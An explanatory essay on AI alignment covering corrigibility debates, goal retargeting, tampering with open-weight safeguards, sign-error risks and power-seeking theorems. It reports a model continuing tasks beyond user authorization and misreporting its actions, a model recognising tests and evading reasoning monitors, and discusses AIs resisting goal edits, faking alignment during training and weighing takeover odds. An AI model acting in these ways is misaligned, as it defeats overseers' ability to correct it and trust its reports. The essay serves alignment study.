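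This also limits how useful information about human values can be. In another forum discussion, one participant argued that such information is easy to collect, by pointing a camera at the world or reading the internet, but that we can't use it because we don't know how to make an AGI produce any particular final effect. Someone replied that a bit of information is, by definition, whatever halves the number of possibilities, so bits that can't narrow the search aren't about human values.

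Fowler's measure avoids that dispute because it counts the length of a program that outputs a working s′. You could append a library of ethics to the instructions for a diamond maximizer and still get an AI that makes diamonds. But the diamond maximizer does show that someone has specified one final effect. If the same method works for other goals, information about human values becomes useful immediately.

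### How exact does the goal have to be?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, argues that developers can avoid having to copy human values exactly into an AI. His essay, part of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of AI. A "sovereign" AI wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so it can run the future without accepting correction. A "corrigible" AI doesn't take over, even though its values aren't quite right. Carlsmith is willing to assume that if a sovereign's values were slightly wrong, the result would be nearly worthless. He thinks developers should aim instead for an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power or resist being switched off.

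Such an AI's most important motivations would concern its actions more than long-term outcomes. For example, an agent might refuse to lie now even though telling the truth will lead it to tell five lies later. An agent that wanted to minimize its total lies would lie now. Carlsmith wants AIs to treat instructions as the first agent treats honesty, so that they obey an order to shut down even though they can't follow any instructions afterwards.

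Carlsmith expects this kind of motivation to survive small errors better. An image classifier can recognise cats reliably even if its concept of a cat differs from ours and certain strange images fool it. If you used the same concept to create the most catlike image possible, the difference would matter much more. Similarly, an AI might have learned "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. Carlsmith sees no reason to assume those cases will be the ones where the AI could take over the world. People's concepts of honesty also differ a little, and we still trust many people in unfamiliar situations.

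The filter is less reliable if something is searching for its gaps. Carlsmith accepts that some AIs will have to pursue long-term results, such as making money over several years, and that their planning will tend to find harmful strategies the prohibitions don't cover. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. An AI that searches a billion plans for the most profitable one could find gaps in schmonesty just as it would find a judge's mistakes.

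Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is the better near-term aim, but they expect attempts to build it to fail. One of their reasons is that an AI with many complicated drives will probably have at least one that is open-ended, meaning that more matter and energy would always satisfy it a little better. If each of n drives independently has a probability q of being open-ended, the chance of at least one is

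1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each drive independently has a 3% chance (q) of being open-ended, an AI with 100 drives has a 95% chance of at least one open-ended drive, while an AI with three has a 9% chance. This risk comes from the complexity of the AI's own motivations, so it would be the same even if human values were simple.

Carlsmith replies that an AI might not have so many drives, and that having an ambitious one isn't enough to make it attempt a takeover. It may also have an aversion to the methods it would need, and it may fear failure. In a simplified form, the AI makes the attempt only if

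P(success) × gain > inhibition + P(failure) × loss,

where the gain is relative to the best outcome it can get by behaving well. With a gain of 10, an inhibition of 3 and a loss of 20, an AI that is 99% sure of success compares 9.9 with 3.2 and makes the attempt. At 60%, it compares 6 with 11 and doesn't. Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares usually imagine the first case, where takeover is almost free. For AIs of intermediate ability, he hopes that people can keep the chance of success low enough for imperfect motivations to be safe.

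Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations unlike its training, because greater intelligence brings new options. For example, natural selection shaped human desires, but contraception later let people satisfy some of them without having children. Carlsmith agrees that this could happen but doubts that it must. He suggests that developers could increase an AI's abilities while it has no way to do serious harm, then train and test it at that level before giving it more freedom. This answer is more convincing for AIs that people can still evaluate than for much more capable ones, and Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives.

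He knows of no argument showing that slightly wrong motivations would probably turn a corrigible AI into a catastrophic one. His own case for error tolerance is largely an intuition, supported by how often current models behave well in new situations. Yudkowsky has said that the book doesn't rely heavily on the old thesis that human values are fragile, because current methods are too crude to come close to the target. He expects training to get some terms of a goal roughly right in familiar cases, but he expects the outcome that scores highest under that learned goal in unfamiliar cases to be far from what anyone hoped for. This worry is mainly about how to give an AI the intended goal, and a shorter goal wouldn't remove it.

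### Scope and persistence in GPT-6.1 Astra

An AI can be very capable and still not reliably do what people intend. For example, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had scrapped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model didn't quite meet the standard for staying within its authorization or for telling users what work it had done.

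Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but in some ways worse than its immediate predecessor. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it would continue with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. A model this capable could almost certainly explain what it means to exceed a user's permission, although the published accounts don't describe a test of that.

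"Don't go beyond what the user has authorized" is also a very short target for anyone who already understands the words. OpenAI evidently wanted the model to meet it, but the model didn't do so reliably. This counts somewhat against the view that a good understanding of human intentions solves most of the problem, and it supports Soares's point that the hard part is making the AI care. It is weaker evidence for his and Yudkowsky's prediction of catastrophe, since unreliable conduct is very different from an attempt to take over.

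The failure may also have come from how the model balanced several things it had learned to do. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. Carlsmith had anticipated this kind of problem. An AI will override a prohibition that has too little weight in order to finish its task, but too much weight makes the AI too cautious to be useful. Specifying the right balance might take only a few bits, but developers still need a way to find it and make the model keep to it in new situations.

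OpenAI's tests caught these faults before release, so checking can work even when installation fails, though it may be getting harder. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's account of GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model that the company did release. The model did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

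If a model can recognise tests, good results can be nearly meaningless. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will fail only 0.05% of tests, and has a 61% chance of passing 1,000 in a row. Testers who took that result at face value would put its failure rate below about 0.3%, when its failure rate in real tasks is 5%.

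## If human values can be swapped in cheaply, can any goal?

A short edit from diamonds to human values would help people who want an aligned AI, but also anyone who wants to redirect that AI afterwards. Suppose s′ has a goal slot containing human values, and someone wants to replace them with another goal, h. Like the first edit, this takes at most K(h|s′) bits for the new goal and a few hundred for everything else. For a one-line definition of diamond, K(h|s′) might be 100 bits, so turning the AI back into a diamond maximizer would take a few hundred bits in total. The original edit may have needed far more, because going from a complex program to a simpler one takes fewer bits than the reverse.

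Pointers have the same weakness. If 24 bits are enough to pick out human values from an AI's concepts, they are also enough to pick out any of its other concepts. Harmful goals that concern people might take especially few bits to install, because an AI that can represent what helps people can also represent much of what hurts them. A goal about something the AI had never encountered would take more bits.

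An AI without a goal slot might be harder to redirect. If its heuristics suited only one goal, as Shah expects of very capable systems, anyone who changed the goal would get a less competent AI until it learned new ones. This would give an AI with human values some protection against hijacking, but would also make it harder to get from s to s′.

### Theft and misuse

An aligned AI serves its alignment target, the person or group whose goals it is supposed to share. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that such an AI may give no weight to the interests of anyone else. The target could instead include every being whose interests matter morally. But someone who stole the AI's weights would effectively be in the designers' position, and could use their alignment techniques to choose a different target.

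West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, argue that better-aligned models may be easier to turn to opposing values, because alignment sharpens a model's distinction between good and bad, which an attacker can then reverse. Emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many subjects, fits this idea but doesn't show that better alignment makes a model more vulnerable. Michael Nielsen goes further in *ASI existential risk* (2025), arguing that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence will confer, whether or not it escapes human control.

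Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model without having to steal it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make this more expensive. Developers also can't recall downloaded copies if they later discover a problem.

So far, defences haven't made tampering much harder. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For every model, at least one kind raised its score for complying with harmful requests above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its score for general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%. Other researchers try to "immunize" models by adjusting their weights so that harmful retraining works badly. Li,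 Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, found that four such methods lost much of their protection when the attacker's data, training method or starting point differed from what the designers had assumed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that its own method slows harmful retraining but doesn't prevent it.

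Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start is more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on certain hazardous biology topics from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, over 10 times more than models with safeguards added after training. But this approach seems to work for precise knowledge and not for propensities such as toxicity, and a goal is more like a propensity. An AI meant to protect people also has to know a lot about what harms them.

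Even for knowledge, removing information may not make it slow to relearn. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that consists of a single number. Suppose the number starts at 0 and moves halfway to a target at each training step. One harmful example has a target of +1 or −1, and safe examples have a target of 0. If the harmful example comes last, the number ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If 10 safe examples follow it, the number ends at about 0.0005 or −0.0005. Its sign reveals the harmful target in both cases, so the model contains the same one bit of information. But if an attacker retrains the model in steps that each cover a tenth of the remaining distance, getting within 0.1 of the harmful target takes 16 steps in the first case and 22 in the second.

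Rosati and colleagues also constructed a model that contains no information about the harmful task and still learns it in one step. They rewrote one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models in a mathematically equivalent form. The rewritten model behaved exactly as before, but after a few hundred steps of retraining it almost matched an unfiltered model on the training questions. It did somewhat worse on new questions, and the comparison covers only short attacks, so filtering may still provide some protection. But the number of bits an attacker has to add is a poor guide to how much work the attack will take.

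### One sign away from the opposite goal

Some mistakes could make an AI meant to have human values far worse than one that makes diamonds. Let V be a utility function that ranks outcomes exactly as people would on reflection. An AI that maximized −V would seek the outcomes people consider worst, and any program that contains V can compute −V with one minus sign. An AI that learns values by watching people could also arrive at −V if it wrongly assumed that people choose what they value least, since reversing both the reward function and the planner, which turns rewards into actions, predicts the same behaviour.

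A diamond maximizer isn't close to any comparably bad AI. Reversing its goal gives an AI that minimizes the amount of diamond. That AI might kill everyone to stop them making diamonds, but it would have no reason to keep people alive and suffering.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, uses the term "hyperexistential risk" for the risk that an AI produces an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. This overlaps with the suffering risks in Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), which involve severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Yudkowsky proposes keeping an AGI's design far from any design that poses a hyperexistential risk.

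He doesn't think developers can do this for ordinary catastrophes, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it. They can only try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other, just as people use calculators even though one that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very similar to one that gives −34. But most simple goals would lead an AI to kill us, not to do something worse. To do something worse, it would have to single out very particular outcomes, so its designers may be able to leave out the information it would need.

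Extortion is another reason to leave it out. Someone threatening an AI that maximized V would do best to threaten the outcome V ranks lowest.

One apparent remedy is to give the AI a decoy:

U = V + W,

where W is an enormous penalty for any piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it. If an error reversed the sign of U, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than paperclips. Yudkowsky rejects this version because the AI would realise that nobody would ever make such paper if W didn't exist. The best way to avoid the penalty would be to delete W, or at least to leave it out of any successor. He suggests penalising some harmless event that would happen occasionally anyway, with a weight small enough that the AI spends little effort preventing it. Even then, the decoy works only if the error reverses the whole sum. If it reversed V before the program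 added W, the AI would maximize −V + W, and W would give it no reason to avoid the worst outcomes.

Yudkowsky prefers that an early AGI never represent human values completely. It would carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators had not approved. If it learned from labelled examples, the people labelling them would give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. This counts against pointers too, because an AI told to learn all human values would also learn what people dread most. Following this advice would mean first retargeting the AI to Fowler's "some other suitable target", such as doing limited tasks.

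A reader on Arbital objected that an AI designed like this wouldn't care whether people died or suffered something worse, and wouldn't help a severely ill person who was begging to die. Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they don't. To find out how much someone values being free of pain, you have to compare it with being in pain.

Yudkowsky's labels partly answer the second reader, since they mark an outcome as bad without indicating how bad it is. They would help little with an AI trained on human writing, which has already read detailed accounts of torture. The AI's goal might not refer to this material, but an attacker could add a pointer to it.

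A commenter in the forum thread *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* thought the risk was small because developers already know about sign errors and look for them. They added that a reversed AI would do the most harm only if it had a correct description of human values, and would otherwise use people as fuel and building material. Developers don't always catch these errors in time, though. A bug once reversed the reward while OpenAI was training its language model GPT-2. The second argument is stronger, because if V is hard to specify, an attempt at it will probably contain errors, and reversing it may not give the worst outcome. But extreme suffering could be easier to specify than everything people value.

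### A different meaning of "retargetable"

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) use the word in a formal sense that doesn't involve the length of an edit. They consider any procedure that takes a setting θ, such as a utility function, and selects an outcome. Let f(A|θ) be the probability that this outcome belongs to a set A. The procedure is retargetable from A to another set, B, if there is a single rearrangement, φ, that reverses every preference for A:

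if f(A|θ) > f(B|θ), then f(B|φ·θ) > f(A|φ·θ).

Their example comes from the video game *Pac-Man*, in which the player moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. Suppose that going left leads to a ghost, which kills the player, and going right leads to a choice between a cherry and an apple. Let A contain only the ghost, and let B contain the cherry and the apple. An agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 in six ways:

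| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Choice | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | A |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | A |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | B |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | B |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | B |

Four of the six orderings put a member of B first, and the other two put the ghost first. In either ghost ordering, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's gives an ordering that favours the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's gives one that favours the apple. The two ghost orderings therefore lead to four different fruit orderings. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if n rearrangements work like this and never produce the same result twice, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. With one way to die and 1,000 ways to survive, only one ordering in 1,001 would put death first.

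The agent doesn't have to maximize utility to be retargetable from A to B. A procedure that takes a number from one to six and chooses the ghost for one and the fruit for anything else is retargetable, but a procedure that always chooses the ghost isn't.

Turner and Tadepalli connect this with power because a player who stays alive keeps more options open. In their sense, an agent seeks power if it moves to situations from which it could do well under a wide range of goals. They expect better training methods to be more retargetable, and give the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with a key in the first room and a sword further on. DQN, an early algorithm, couldn't learn to leave the first room, so changing the rewards couldn't make it leave. A better algorithm would train an agent to stay if the key was worth more and to go for the sword if the two rewards were swapped. They infer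 that once training is good enough for complicated real-world tasks, most choices of reward will produce agents that seek power.

The theorem doesn't show that any particular trained system will seek power, because it counts rearrangements of a setting, and developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them at random. Turner and Tadepalli note that the results aren't concerning if an AI is aligned or isn't retargetable, and are less worrying if it is retargetable only in its immediate actions. A trained agent also needn't pursue its reward, and they call it speculation that different rewards would give a very capable agent different internal goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the broader argument that misaligned AGI would seek power is credible but not yet established.

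Retargetability in this sense also doesn't guarantee that the edit is short. Swapping two outcomes out of a million takes about 40 bits to describe, but an arbitrary rearrangement of all million takes about 18.5 million bits.

### Editing before and after the AI runs

For most goals, an AI can do more to achieve the goal if nobody changes it. Suppose a running diamond maximizer expects to make 100 units of diamond if people leave it alone, and one unit if engineers give it human values. If resisting them has a 20% chance of success and costs nothing, it expects

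0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1 = 20.8

units from resisting, so it resists even though it will probably fail. This fits Soares's prediction, in his MIRI essay, that a mature superintelligence won't let anyone touch its goal. An AI with human values might resist for the same reason if it thought the new goal was worse.

Editing s doesn't require the AI's consent, because the AI that s describes doesn't exist yet and can't object. The automaton will build from s′ just as it would from s. The same is true of finished weights in storage, which do nothing until someone runs them.

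Training is a less clear case because the network runs throughout. No AI exists yet to resist an edit made to the recipe before training, but one does exist when someone changes the reward halfway through. According to *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025), some early evidence suggests that sufficiently advanced AI systems may reason about whether and how people are training them, and decide how to respond. Such an AI could pretend to adopt the new goal while keeping the old one. A running copy might also try to stop people from editing the stored text.

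A corrigible AI would let engineers change its goal even if doing so set back its current goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, where an AI's goals match people's goals now, from dynamic alignment, where they continue to match as people change their minds. A single edit to s could be enough for static alignment. Dynamic alignment requires either an AI that wants whatever people currently want or a reliable way for people to update its goals while it runs, which corrigibility would provide. Corrigibility would also reduce how much the edit had to get right at the start, because engineers could correct or add to the goal later.

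Removing the motive to resist isn't enough to make an AI corrigible. In the example above, the engineers could use Armstrong's method to make the AI indifferent, crediting it with 99 extra units whenever they changed its goal. But it would then have no reason to keep the mechanism for changing its goal working, or to build one into its successors.

A corrigible AI also needs a rule for whose corrections to accept. If it accepts them from anyone, a thief can redirect it without editing the weights. Accepting them only from its developers makes it safer while it runs on their computers, but the developers could still misuse it, and dynamic alignment would keep it working for them through long, complicated plans. Anyone who had copied the weights could also remove this restriction before starting the AI.
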